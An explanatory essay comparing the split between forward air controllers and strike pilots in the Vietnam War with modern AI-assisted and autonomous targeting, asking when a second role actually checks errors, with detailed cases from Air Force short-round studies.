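# Forward air controllers and AI-assisted strikes: does separating the person who marks a target from the one who strikes it keep a human check?

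## What is a forward air controller, and which AI systems invite the comparison?

A forward air controller (FAC) is a person who finds a target for an air attack, marks it, and clears separate aircraft to attack it. In the Vietnam War the controller usually flew a light propeller aircraft and talked by radio with the troops below, while faster aircraft carried the bombs. The US military defines the airborne kind more narrowly, as a specially trained aviation officer who controls, from the air, aircraft engaged in close air support (Digman, 2009, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems in a Forward Air Controller (Airborne) Role*). Today's successor is the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), whose certification gives them authority to let an attacking aircraft release its weapons.

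Close air support is air attack on an enemy so near friendly troops that each mission has to be coordinated in detail with their movement and fire. *Mosquitoes to Wolves* (Lester, 1997), a history of the airborne controllers by an officer who flew as one, traces the idea to the first years of military aviation and calls it one of the most divisive topics between soldiers and airmen. It is dangerous because friendly troops are so close to the target. The US Air Force used the term "short round" for an air attack that mistakenly hit friendly troops or civilians.

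Software now does parts of the same work. In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington that machines may produce targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People usually propose putting a second party between the choice of a target and the strike, and the Vietnam controllers are a precedent for that remedy.

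### One aircraft to find, another to strike

It is hard to see people on the ground from a fast jet. One fighter-bomber pilot told the journalist Jonathan Schell that crews flew at four or five hundred knots and could see little. *Lines of descent* (Gregory, 2012), an essay on the origins of drone warfare, quotes his remark that after more than a hundred missions he had "never seen a body or a person yet". At 450 knots an aircraft covers about 230 metres a second, so it passes a half-kilometre tree line in just over two seconds.

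The O-1 Bird Dog, a small single-engine Cessna, could fly as slowly as 40 miles an hour and hold a tight turn to keep one spot in view. Its pilots were supposed to stay above 1,500 feet but usually flew much lower because, as one of them said, they could not see people at all from a thousand feet. They also flew over the same district day after day, so they knew what was normal there, which a jet crew arriving from a distant base did not. Gregory quotes one controller who knew how many villagers should be in the rice fields around each village. Too many might mean visitors, and too few might mean trouble was on the way.

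Fuel also limited how long jets could search for targets. In the Korean War, F-84s flying from southern Japan could stay only about 30 minutes at the bomb line, the boundary beyond which aircraft could attack without a controller's direction. The line was normally five to eight miles in front of the troops. Between the line and the troops, Lester writes, the Air Force did not intend to strike unless someone had clearly marked the target, pilots could readily identify friendly positions, and a controller was watching. With so little time, a jet pilot needed someone else to have found the target already. The slow aircraft, however, could carry few weapons.

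Airmen were spotting targets for others to attack before there were jets. In the First World War, aircraft with radios directed artillery fire onto particular targets, and by August 1916 such units made up 45 of Germany's 81 observation groups. From 1915, "contact patrol" aircraft also tracked the infantry's advance when shelling had cut the telephone lines. In Italy in the Second World War, a veteran fighter-bomber pilot with the call sign "Rover Joe" sat on high ground near the front and picked targets for flights of four aircraft that arrived every half hour. Slow spotter aircraft were first paired with jets in Korea, on 9 July 1950. Two lieutenants, James Bryant and Frank Mitchell, could not get the radios in their own light aircraft to work, so they rode in two others, and each directed about ten flights of F-80 jets that day. The controllers soon moved to the faster T-6 trainer and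 became known as the "Mosquitoes".

So the split began mainly as a way to deal with speed, fuel and a collapsing front line. Commanders also valued controllers as protection against mistakes. Major General Edward Almond, who commanded a corps in Korea, thought a controller on the ground was essential to making sure that bombs hit enemy troops and not friendly ones. In that role, the controller catches the pilot's errors. For software that chooses targets, the relevant question is whether the pilot could catch the controller's errors.

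The following terms help in comparing that system with later ones. The designator is the person or machine that picks out a particular target. The shooter is the pilot, crew or machine that releases the weapon or guides it in. The mark is the signal that shows the shooter where the target is, and clearance is permission to release a weapon on one attack. In Vietnam, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force (2015), the mark was typically smoke from a white phosphorus rocket, and the strike pilot could attack only once the controller had cleared him "hot". The rules of engagement, a force's orders on when, where and with whose approval it may attack, governed the whole process.

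### Three modern arrangements

An attack is a series of separate tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, lists several that machines can take over: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the weapon in its final approach. A military can divide these tasks between people and machines in many ways, three of which invite comparison with the FAC.

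In the first arrangement, software nominates a target, a person approves it, and a crew or missile strikes. The software is an AI decision-support system, which detects, ranks or recommends targets for people to act on. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that any harm from such a system is indirect, because a false identification kills someone only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

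The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used in Gaza. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lavender combines patterns of phone calls and messaging, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, ranks people by score, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, nominates buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel says that a human operator must approve every lethal or destructive action. In the vocabulary above, the software is the designator, and the second role belongs to an approver who may have seen the target only through the software's summary.

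In the second arrangement, the roles are reversed. A person selects the target and software completes the attack, using what is called a semi-autonomous weapon because it attacks only targets a person has selected. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes an old example, the radar-homing missile. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. After some distance, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and flies into it, with no human supervision after launch. If the radar is on the roof of a school, nothing in that sequence will reveal it. Newer semi-autonomous weapons are small and cheap. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module that guides a drone to its target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. In this arrangement the shooter is a machine that is closer to the target than any person but may be unable to recognize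 that the target is wrong.

In the third arrangement, software does both jobs. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It doesn't have to contain AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles, is a long-serving example. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, Phalanx in its automatic mode can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, and it can reportedly track six at a time.

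A gun that shoots at fast objects approaching a warship can go wrong in only a few ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that developers now propose to move autonomous targeting from such confined settings to ground fighting and cities, using software that is trained instead of programmed and behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. The move has started. In September, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reported on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target, using a map that people had drawn.

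In the third arrangement, as that map shows, somebody decides beforehand what kinds of target the weapon may attack and where, but nobody looks at the individual target. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US military, argues that people are always in control of such weapons because people design them, give them their missions, and decide when and where to use them. This argument has some force as a claim about responsibility but much less as a claim about checking, because a person who approved an area on Monday has no evidence about the truck that drives into it on Tuesday.

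The boundaries between the arrangements are not firm. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage what the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Changing from manual to auto-fire moves the same equipment from the first arrangement to the third. Definitions of autonomy also vary. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) holds that it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use today, but it uses the term for machines that range over a wide battlefield for long periods with no supervisor to consult, which leaves out systems like Phalanx.

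### When a second role counts as a check

A second person is a check on the first only if they can both detect the first person's mistakes and stop the attack. Suppose a controller puts smoke on the wrong tree line. The pilot is free to hold the bomb, but has no reason to if only smoke and trees are visible. Seeing friendly troops' marker panels beside the smoke would give the pilot a reason. An operator watching a missile's camera feed might realise, three seconds before impact, that the building ahead is a clinic, but can't prevent the strike without a working link to divert the missile.

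Catching a wrong target depends more on the checker's evidence than on diligence. In a second look, someone other than the designator examines the target, using their own evidence, before the weapon is released. If the checker and the designator rely on the same wrong information, the result is a shared error, which the checker cannot catch however careful the check. Suppose ten of a hundred nominated targets are wrong, six of them because a file holds an out-of-date address. An approver who consults the same file can catch at most four of the ten, and adding more approvers with the same file does not raise that limit.

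An operator can also have evidence and not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, and Blanchard and Bruun worry that it could turn the person in the first arrangement into a passive approver. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an American delegation that made much the same point to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons: an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". Overload makes this worse. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reported remarks made on 1 December 2026 by Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition official, about pilots who will direct uncrewed aircraft alongside their own. Cropsey said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming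 operators. These pilots would be doing something close to a FAC's job, with far more data coming in.

Diplomats and lawyers mostly discuss these matters in terms of meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) report that it had become a major theme of UN talks by May 2014. *Meaningful Human Command* objects that the word "control" clashes with delegation even among people, since armies expect subordinate commanders to act on their own. Whether a second role works as a check is a smaller question than whether anyone has meaningful control, and easier to test. The two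 questions can have different answers, since a commander can be fully answerable for a strike that nobody checked.

### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have compared air controllers with newer machines, though to answer other questions. Digman, a Marine pilot and qualified controller, asked in 2009 whether the crews of remotely piloted aircraft could take over the airborne controller's job, and concluded that they could not yet. Their cameras showed too narrow a field, they had one radio where a crewed aircraft had at least two, and they often sat outside the theatre of war, away from the troops whose plans they needed to know. The equipment has changed considerably since, but his list still fairly describes what a controller has to know. Gregory placed the Vietnam controllers, along with the sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, among the forerunners of the armed drone. He was concerned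 with how watching from above affects the watcher. One controller told Schell that the work became "completely impersonal".

The closest comparison appears in *Doctrine vs Reality*, published on The Cove, an Australian Army professional website. It contrasts the old division between observer and weapon crew with the first-person-view drone, whose pilot finds the target through goggles and strikes it within seconds. *Doctrine vs Reality* calls the old division "a structural check against misidentification" and recommends that armies preserve it. Alexei Hoffman, a former US Army forward observer writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, draws nearly the opposite lesson. In Ukraine in 2023 he watched two soldiers, one flying a drone and the other doing everything else, complete in ninety seconds a sequence that the US Army spreads across a whole team. He argues that the old checks were divided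 among different people because no one soldier had all the information, and that a drone feed beside a map of friendly positions now gives one soldier most of it. Hoffman sees the observer's training and certification as the safeguard. He adds that in Project Shrike, an American system in which software writes the request for artillery fire and a soldier accepts or rejects it, no manual specifies what that soldier must know.

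The two disagree about whether separation is worth the time it takes, but the Cove article's own description of artillery suggests that separation alone does not provide much of a check. The mortar crew fires on the data it receives. It does not choose the target and usually cannot see it, so it cannot tell a good target from a bad one. In that system, the observer and whoever approves the mission provide the check. A strike pilot in Vietnam was at least above the target, where he could look for himself and talk by radio.

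## How did the controller and the strike pilot check each other in Vietnam?

A strike pilot over Vietnam could often see whether he was about to bomb friendly troops if someone had shown him where they were, but he could rarely tell whether the people under a patch of jungle were enemy soldiers. He relied on the controller for that, and the controller relied on the troops below, Vietnamese officials and his own memory of the district.

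Lester reprints a radio exchange from an August 1968 article in *Air Force Magazine*, which he offers as typical of the work. In it, a controller with the call sign Cider 45 directs two F-100 jets, flown by Sabre 21, the leader, and Sabre 22, his wingman. Nearly everything goes well and the men congratulate each other a good deal, so the exchange is better evidence of what crews were supposed to do than of what they usually did. The official procedure, including the calls that the magazine left out, appears in *Fire Support Coordination in the Republic of Vietnam*, a manual issued in about 1970 by Military Assistance Command, Vietnam, the American headquarters for the war.

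### Request and approval

A planned strike started with a request from the troops. For example, a battalion commander who wanted a landing zone bombed before a helicopter assault sent his brigade the map coordinates, a time and a short description of the target. Each headquarters above him ranked the requests and passed them up, and an Air Force liaison officer reviewed them at every level. Planners near Saigon then chose the aircraft and bombs, and the controller heard that evening which strikes he would direct the next day. Any of these headquarters could turn down a request, but they had to judge it without seeing the target.

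Friendly troops, villagers and enemy fighters were so mixed together that a Vietnamese province chief, or someone above him, also had to approve every strike. He might know things about a village that no American knew. But for ordinary American operations, he had usually approved strikes across a ground commander's whole area in advance, so he had no say in the individual targets picked there later.

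When a company ran into the enemy unexpectedly, its request went by radio directly to the air support centre for that part of the country. The headquarters in between listened in, and the request stood unless they objected, although the corps staff still had to approve it. Lester reports that jets already in the air on less urgent missions reached the controller in 15 to 20 minutes, and that jets waiting on the ground normally had bombs on the target in 35 to 40 minutes.

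The manual calls a wait of up to 40 minutes adequate for the average situation, because a ground commander usually needed about that long to find out where his own men were and how many enemies he faced. So some of the delay was time spent gathering the information that made a strike safe. But the wait could also outlast the fighting, since one Air Force study found that half of all clashes between troops ended within 20 minutes. Artillery commanders, who needed similar permissions to fire near populated places, waited about seven minutes on average and sometimes never got an answer.

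### Briefing the pilots

Before the jets arrived, the controller called each artillery headquarters responsible for the area. Each told him where friendly troops were, confirmed the target's coordinates and gave him permission to bomb. He then called the commander of the nearest friendly troops. The usual map coordinates only placed a target within a square 100 metres across, so he asked for the target's distance and direction from something he could recognize from the air, such as a white boulder near a ford. During the strike he listened to the jet pilots, the troops and his own headquarters on three radios. The troops or the headquarters could tell him to stop or to change the target.

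Sabre 21, the strike pilot, began by listing his bombs. Cider 45, the controller, answered that the target was a known Viet Cong position. He said mortar fire had come from it the night before, there was at least one heavy machine gun nearby, and ground fire had hit the controller who flew there that morning. Nobody was shooting at Cider 45 as he said this. The jet pilots heard a reasonable case for the target, but it was based on events before they arrived. If the troops had misjudged where the mortar was, neither pilot could have known.

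The pilots could, however, check for themselves where the friendly troops were. Cider 45 told them that an American artillery base stood on a bald hilltop about 700 metres southwest of the target. He wanted them to attack from southeast to northwest and turn right after each drop, so that they never flew over the base. Sabre 21 repeated this as friendly troops 700 metres to his left, which is correct for a jet heading northwest. After coming down through the cloud, he reported that he thought he could see the base. If Cider 45 had confused southwest with northeast, Sabre 21 might have noticed, because the hilltop would have been on the wrong side.

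Cider 45 later reported that the jets met him at 10 minutes past the hour and were over the target from 15 to 33 minutes past. The briefing took most of the first five minutes, which was short compared with the time it took to get jets there.

### Marking the troops and the target

Cider 45 kept the jets waiting while he got final clearance from the Army on another radio. He did not ask the artillery base to mark itself, since it was easy to see. Troops under trees had to show where they were, usually with coloured smoke grenades. Under the manual's procedure, the ground commander lit the smoke only when the controller asked, and did not say what colour it was. The controller named the colour he saw, and the commander said whether it was correct.

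By naming the colour first, the controller showed that he had seen the smoke himself. If the commander had announced yellow smoke, an enemy listening in could have lit yellow smoke too, and a hurried controller would have been looking for the colour he had just heard. When the target was close, the controller insisted on at least three smokes, one at each end of the friendly line and one in the middle.

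Next the controller fired a smoke rocket at the target. The ground commander compared the smoke with the place the enemy fire was coming from and told the controller how far to move the mark. If the rocket had landed far from the target, the controller fired another. In the magazine exchange this step appears only with the last bomb, when Cider 45 dropped a smoke can and asked the Army whether it was in the right place. The Army replied that it was close, but that the bomb should land ten metres short of it.

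The strike pilot waited until then to report that he saw the mark. The commander knew roughly where the enemy was, so he could catch a rocket that had landed in the wrong place, but the pilot could usually confirm only that he was looking at the same smoke as the controller.

### Clearance and correction

Airmen called an attack run "wet" if the pilot was allowed to release weapons and "dry" if he was not. According to Military Assistance Command, Vietnam, the controller had to clear each aircraft separately on every run, once he could see that it was properly lined up. He therefore had to fly where he could watch both the jet and the target. The two jets directed by the controller Cider 45 dropped eight bombs in six wet runs. He spoke the words of clearance on five of them. Even in this model exchange, he left out those words once, telling Sabre 21 only to bomb the same place as his wingman.

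The most useful moment in the exchange came when Cider 45 mistakenly left a request for clearance unanswered. He had told Sabre 22 to drop his last bomb into the smoke from his leader's bomb. Sabre 22 asked if he was cleared, got no answer, asked again, and flew over the target without dropping. Cider 45 had been listening on another radio to the Army, whose soldiers had spotted something new and wanted the bomb somewhere else. If Sabre 22 had been free to treat silence as permission, the bomb would have gone to the old spot. Silence counted as consent among the headquarters that passed requests upward, but as refusal at the moment of release. Treating it as refusal is safer when the person who can say no may be busy.

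After each drop, the controller gave a correction in metres from the last explosion. When friendly troops were close, he usually had one jet drop first, then kept both jets high until the ground commander had looked up and confirmed that the bomb was on target. This could catch an error that everyone had missed, but only after one bomb had fallen.

A strike pilot could also find a target for the controller to confirm, the reverse of the usual order. While Cider 45 was flying low to inspect the damage, one of the Sabre pilots warned him that someone was shooting at him, and said he could see the flashes. Cider 45 heard the shots, then saw the gun, marked it and cleared Sabre 22 to attack.

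Several people could stop a strike. The ground commander could do so through the controller, for instance if he thought a jet was about to fly over his men. The controller could refuse a strike as close to the troops as their commander wanted, although in an extreme emergency the commander could insist and take responsibility. The controller approved or disapproved the strike, but under the command's manual the strike pilots were still responsible for aborting if they saw danger developing. In Laos, where political restrictions were tighter, a flight was not to bomb if the target or the instructions were in doubt, or if the flight leader decided against it.

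After the strike, Cider 45 told the pilots what they had hit. He credited them with a gun position, an automatic weapon, one confirmed death and two more estimated deaths. He could see only smoke and leaves where the first bomb fell, and he expected soldiers to search the area later that day. He also reported that every bomb had landed within ten metres. That is hard to believe, because the manual estimates that when a jet drops bombs of this kind in a 45-degree dive, half of them land within 300 feet (about 90 metres) of the target. A bomb could still land in the wrong place after a correct mark and a correct clearance, which is one reason to keep attack runs from passing over friendly troops.

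### The 1966 rules

The rules of engagement fixed much of this procedure. Before 1965, they let only Vietnamese airmen control strikes, while American controllers gave advice. The United States relaxed that restriction as its own troops arrived. A major revision in 1966, which Lester summarizes, required the province chief or a higher authority to approve every target, except in areas the American command had declared free of friendly forces and civilians. The controller had to get the ground commander's permission before clearing an attack. At all times, he had to keep the target or its marker in view and know where the friendly troops were.

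When American aircraft supported South Vietnamese troops, a Vietnamese observer or controller had to fly with the American controller, and he could break off the strike whenever he thought it necessary. He had nearly the same view of the ground as the American, but he could talk to the troops in their own language and might understand better what people in the fields were doing.

The same rules allowed strikes without some of these people. A Vietnamese controller could support American troops if no American one was available. If there was no controller at all, the ground commander or an American pilot supporting the operation could designate the target. Some Americans thought restrictions on the armed forces had gone much too far. In *Vietnam Rules of Engagement Declassified* (1985), Senator Barry Goldwater blamed civilian managers for denying the military a victory.

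A strike for South Vietnamese troops involved five roles: the province chief, the ground commander, the controller, the Vietnamese observer and the strike pilot. A strike for an American unit usually involved four. The province chief and the ground commander, neither of whom was in a cockpit, supplied most of the knowledge about who was on the ground. The province chief had reports from his districts, and the ground commander knew where his own men were and where the shooting came from. Describing the system as one person marking and another bombing leaves both of them out.

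Soldiers could light smoke, call on the radio and complain about a jet overhead, so any strike near them had to take account of what they said. Villagers had no radios or smoke grenades, and could influence a strike only if an official or the controller already knew they were there. Lester writes that the Americans could not tell whether enemy forces were in a village unless the villagers came forward to report them. The procedure was therefore much better at catching a bomb aimed at friendly troops than one aimed at the wrong village.

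### What the controller knew

The controller got to know his district by searching the ground by eye, which took up to 60 per cent of his flying time. In June 1965 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, ordered a regular programme of these flights, and the staff divided the country into more than 200 sectors, each small enough for an O-1 to cover in about two hours. A controller needed at least a month to learn his sector. He memorized roads, streams and buildings because he could not fully trust the maps. He also had to learn when villagers ate, slept and worked, and how they travelled. When the pattern changed, he told the province chief, who might join the next flight to look for himself.

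These flights produced more than 60 per cent of all targets in South Vietnam. So in many cases, the person who found a target also had to verify that it was legitimate. A second opinion had to come from the province chief or the ground commander.

Even a good controller often had little evidence of who was on the ground. From 1,500 feet, the double and triple layers of jungle hid the ground completely, and only an experienced man could spot anything that wasn't moving. A former controller said that a man standing still under a tree, in full view of the aircraft, could go unseen. In open country, controllers struggled to tell people apart. The journalist J. S. Butz compared it to flying over Manhattan at a thousand feet "and trying to pick out all the Italians". An average controller saw clearly identifiable Viet Cong troops only three or four times a year. One of his main methods was to fly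 with the back windows open and listen for shots. He presumed the shots were hostile, but he couldn't tell from them who else was below.

There were also too few controllers for most of the war. The Air Force had 144 in Southeast Asia in January 1965 and 224 at the end of the year, and by October 1966 it had filled only slightly more than half of the authorized posts. A 1966 study found that aircraft covered only 65 per cent of the sectors every day. The organization in charge of the controllers first reached full strength around December 1969, when American troops were already leaving.

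Turnover made the shortage worse. In 1968 about 80 new controllers arrived each month to replace those going home, and the force numbered 668 that October. At that rate, roughly one controller in eight was in his first month and still learning his sector.

The Air Force argued for years about whether controllers needed experience as fighter pilots. Major General Thomas Corbin, who commanded its special air warfare centre, warned in 1967 that inexperienced pilots could cause errors of judgement and needless casualties. Others replied that any competent pilot could become a good controller in about three months, and evidence at Air Force headquarters showed no great difference in performance between controllers with and without fighter experience. A former fighter pilot knew what a bomb would do and what a jet could manage, but he could not know from that experience which hamlet people had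 moved into overnight.

### Strikes with fewer people checking

The province chief's approval was the first check to be lost. In "specified strike zones", which many people called free-fire areas, South Vietnamese corps commanders authorized attacks without further political clearance. A controller might still direct the jets, but he, the pilots and the headquarters all relied on the same earlier decision that no civilians were there. If families had stayed or come back, they were all wrong, and probably only the controller could find out, by seeing the families himself. Jonathan Schell and others reported on these failures of the system.

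In bad weather the pilot could lose sight of the target. Rowley (1972), in *USAF FAC Operations in Southeast Asia 1961-1965*, describes a battle in the early summer of 1966 in which cloud hung 200 to 400 feet above the ground. Controllers talked the fighters through their attacks, and the divisional commander credited them with saving two American companies. The pilots could do little to correct the controllers, so the strikes' success depended on the controllers being right about where everyone was. At night or in heavy cloud, a ground radar station could steer a jet to a computed release point, sometimes within 250 metres of friendly troops. According to Project CHECO, the Air Force's programme of wartime historical studies, controllers directed some strikes during the 1968 siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh, radar stations directed others, and occasionally the leader of the attacking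 flight directed his own.

Gunships did the jobs of both the controller's aircraft and the attacker's. The AC-47, a transport plane with three rapid-firing guns in its side, circled over an outpost at night, dropped flares and shot at what they lit up. Before firing, its crew had to be in radio contact with the ground commander, through a Vietnamese observer on board, and the commander had to ask for fire. He was in effect the designator. The crew also had much longer to look than the pilot of a diving jet, because the AC-47 flew slowly and circled one outpost.

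In June 1969 the Air Force also began arming some controllers. Commanders had rejected the idea in 1965, apparently because they feared that an armed controller would start acting like a fighter pilot. They changed their minds because small enemy groups kept disappearing before the jets arrived. In a ten-week trial, controllers in armed OV-10s, a faster twin-engined aircraft, handled 78 of 98 requests for support by themselves. They took seven minutes on average to respond, compared with 35 to 40 for jets on ground alert. When a controller attacked by himself, the troops who had asked for help could still correct him, but he did not have to give a second pilot his reasons for attacking.

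Over North Vietnam, controllers had no friendly troops or province chief to consult. Ground fire had made the southern coastal plain too dangerous for O-1s, so from June 1967 controllers flew there in two-seat F-100s with the call sign Misty. They kept above 400 knots and seldom stayed for long below 4,500 feet. According to Project CHECO's October 1969 report on these jet controllers, one man flew while the other searched and took photographs through a telephoto lens, and they called for fighters if they agreed that a target looked promising. This provided a limited second opinion, since both men saw the ground from the same fast aircraft. They needed at least 20 missions to become properly trained in this work.

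The strike pilots had much less practice than the controllers, and many did not know what a camouflaged truck looked like from the air. One flight leader with more than 30 missions in the area had attacked gun sites and trucks many times, but after riding along with a Misty crew he said that he had just seen one of each for the first time. Attacks with a jet controller produced more than twice as many reports of damage as attacks without one. This is good evidence that controllers helped pilots hit things, but it does not show how often those things were what the controllers believed them to be.

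## When did that check fail, and why?

The check failed most often because neither the controller nor the pilot knew that friendly troops were close to the target. The evidence comes from the US Air Force's own accident studies, which describe each confirmed short round and give what investigators thought was the main cause. The studies are detailed about bombs that fell on friendly soldiers but contain far less about villagers who were mistaken for the enemy and bombed as planned.

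### The Air Force's count

Adamcik (1972), in *Short Rounds*, described 12 incidents from 1971, nine of them in strikes with a controller. He found no new causes. As in earlier years, visibility or radio contact was poor, crews were very eager to finish the job, or a ground commander had not said where all his men were.

Project CHECO's *Short Rounds* (1977) covers January 1972 to August 1973, when American air operations in Southeast Asia ended. Its appendix lists 69 incidents, or three to four a month, up from one a month in 1971. North Vietnam had begun a major offensive in late March 1972, and General John Vogt, commander of the Seventh Air Force, told his units that more missions close to troops meant more risk. The table sorts the incidents by main cause and by whether a controller was directing the strike.

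| Main cause | With a controller | Without a controller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly troops or civilians nobody knew were there | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Poor judgement by aircrew, including controllers | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Wrong target identified | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Aircraft malfunction | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Inaccurate bombing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No single cause | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bomb malfunction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong coordinates | 0 | 2 | 2 |
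| Crew error in procedure | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Enemy interference on the radio | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Poor judgement on the ground | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unconfirmed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **42** | **27** | **69** |

Gunships carried out 14 of the 27 strikes without a controller, and nearly all of the other 13 were bombing by radar or navigation equipment. By Project CHECO's figures, the 42 strikes with a controller killed 82 people, an average of about two per accident. The gunships killed 4, and the other 13 strikes killed 67, an average of about five per accident. The difference may be partly because a controller watching the ground could stop the attack after the first bombs, as controllers often did. Aircraft bombing by instruments also tended to drop everything in a single pass.

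None of these figures gives a failure rate, which would require the number of strikes of each kind and the number of errors caught in time. A study of confirmed accidents doesn't include a pilot who noticed smoke in the wrong place and flew past without bombing. Without both counts, the 42 and the 27 can't show whether controllers made strikes safer.

The list of accidents is incomplete. Until September 1972, a strike counted as a short round only if it killed or injured someone. The Air Force changed the definition after a gunship fired on the wrong side of the border in Laos and wrecked an official's house, next door to the provincial governor's. No one was hurt, and nobody reported the strike until the local press accused the CIA of trying to assassinate the governor. From March 1973, investigators worked by telephone and message instead of visiting the scene.

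Adamcik found that ground commanders often did not report short rounds. *Amicicide* (Shrader, 1982), a US Army study of friendly fire, suggests that commanders might keep quiet because they feared for their reputation, worried about the morale of the survivors, or did not want to quarrel with the units that supported them. Sometimes they never learned whose fire had killed their men.

### Troops nobody knew about

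In 21 incidents up to February 1973, the people conducting the strike did not know that friendly troops or civilians were near the target. Troops marked their position during the strike in only one. Project CHECO judged that marking might have prevented 11 of the incidents, and criticized controllers and pilots for not asking for it. But marking a position with smoke helps only if the troops know that a strike is coming. On 14 September 1972, jets bombed a planned target that two armies' headquarters had approved. A unit was 200 metres away, and its commander had not heard about the strike.

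On 9 September that autumn, a South Vietnamese battalion commander requested a strike without knowing exactly where a neighbouring battalion was. The controller fired smoke rockets to mark the target, and the commander corrected his aim until the fifth rocket landed nearly 1,000 metres west of the original coordinates. The controller checked again where the friendly troops were, but he did not ask why the target had moved so far. The bombs hit the neighbouring battalion. Investigators thought the commander might have reconsidered if the controller had asked.

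On 21 October the controller did query the target, after corrections from the ground had again moved it a long way, this time to an earth-walled enclosure beside an airfield. The ground commander confirmed it, and the strike killed 3 people and wounded 17. The bombs landed up to 200 metres too far along, but the main cause was that the ground commander did not know where another unit was. The query did not catch this mistake because the controller had put it to the person who was mistaken.

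Only someone with separate information could expose an error of this kind, and the controller still had to believe them. On 3 April 1972, a few days into the North Vietnamese offensive, a controller saw tank tracks beside a South Vietnamese navy observation post near the coast. The army division responsible for the area told him the nearest friendly troops were three kilometres away. The crew of an American warship said the compound was friendly. The controller asked the division again, it replied that the men there had left, and he decided the ship's information was out of date. The strike killed 2 people and wounded 19.

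His decision was reasonable, because the division was the proper authority and positions were changing quickly. But he resolved two conflicting reports by checking again with the source of one of them. He could have asked somebody to contact the observation post by radio.

Later that month, a ground commander outside the chain of approval stopped a strike. An AC-119 gunship had lost some of its navigation equipment, and its crew did not know their position. They described what they saw to the ground commander controlling them, who said they were over enemy territory and cleared them to fire. The other commander, who happened to be listening, called that he thought the gunship was over friendly troops, and the crew stopped. The commander in control cleared them to fire again, and the other commander objected again. Six people had already been wounded, and more probably would have been if he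 had left the decision to the commander in control.

The Vietnamese observer on board another gunship did something similar on 25 December 1972. The crew had checked the target with several instruments, and every reading indicated that it was the right one. While they were firing, he began to think that there were too many buildings for the place they were supposed to be attacking. He spoke to South Vietnamese officers on the ground, who told him to cease fire while they checked the coordinates. The instruments were working properly, and investigators suspected that the South Vietnamese army had supplied a bad target. The crew could use the instruments only to confirm that they had reached the coordinates, but the observer also considered whether the place looked like an enemy position.

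### Smoke, fuel and the pressure to drop

The deadliest of the 42 strikes with a controller took place on 4 July 1972 near Quang Tri, in the far north of South Vietnam. Enemy troops were reported to be in a villa. Two F-4s arrived short of fuel, and cloud hid the target from every direction except the north. The ground commander had wanted them to attack towards the northeast, but he agreed to a north–south run.

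The controller marked the target, and the ground commander corrected the mark. A light wind was blowing the smoke southeast, towards friendly troops. The controller cleared the wingman, who dropped all his bombs at once to save fuel. The flight leader followed him down and dropped his own bombs without clearance, off the agreed heading. The ground commander sent another correction during the leader's run, but the bombs fell before the controller could pass it on. They landed 200 to 300 metres from the target, killing 11 people and wounding 30.

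The ground commander said afterwards that he had reported friendly troops 700 metres to the southeast, but the controller disputed this. Either way, the pilot saw smoke where he expected it and no sign that it had moved. The ground commander could have noticed the movement, and apparently did, but his warning had to go through the controller and arrived seconds late. Waiting for clearance would have given the warning time to arrive.

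The investigator, apparently of this same strike, wrote that the "stigma attached to" returning to base with bombs "must be removed". Headquarters counted a mission as effective if the crew got rid of its bombs. He thought this had caused some short rounds, wasted bombs in many other cases, and made pilots cynical about procedure. Pilots had the right to abort, but it didn't help if they thought using it would count against them. At least nine of the 69 accounts mention aircraft running low on fuel, which meant the crew had to drop soon or carry the bombs home.

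A controller could give way to pressure too. On 28 September 1972, one of two F-4s south of Quang Tri dropped its first bombs beyond the target, and the pilot said his release gear had not worked properly. The controller did not want to clear the pilot again and asked to send him home. The Vietnamese ground commander and an American Marine adviser thought the river between the target and their men left enough room for error, and the controller cleared him. His second drop landed about 100 metres from the target and his third about 1,000 metres from it, killing one person and wounding seven.

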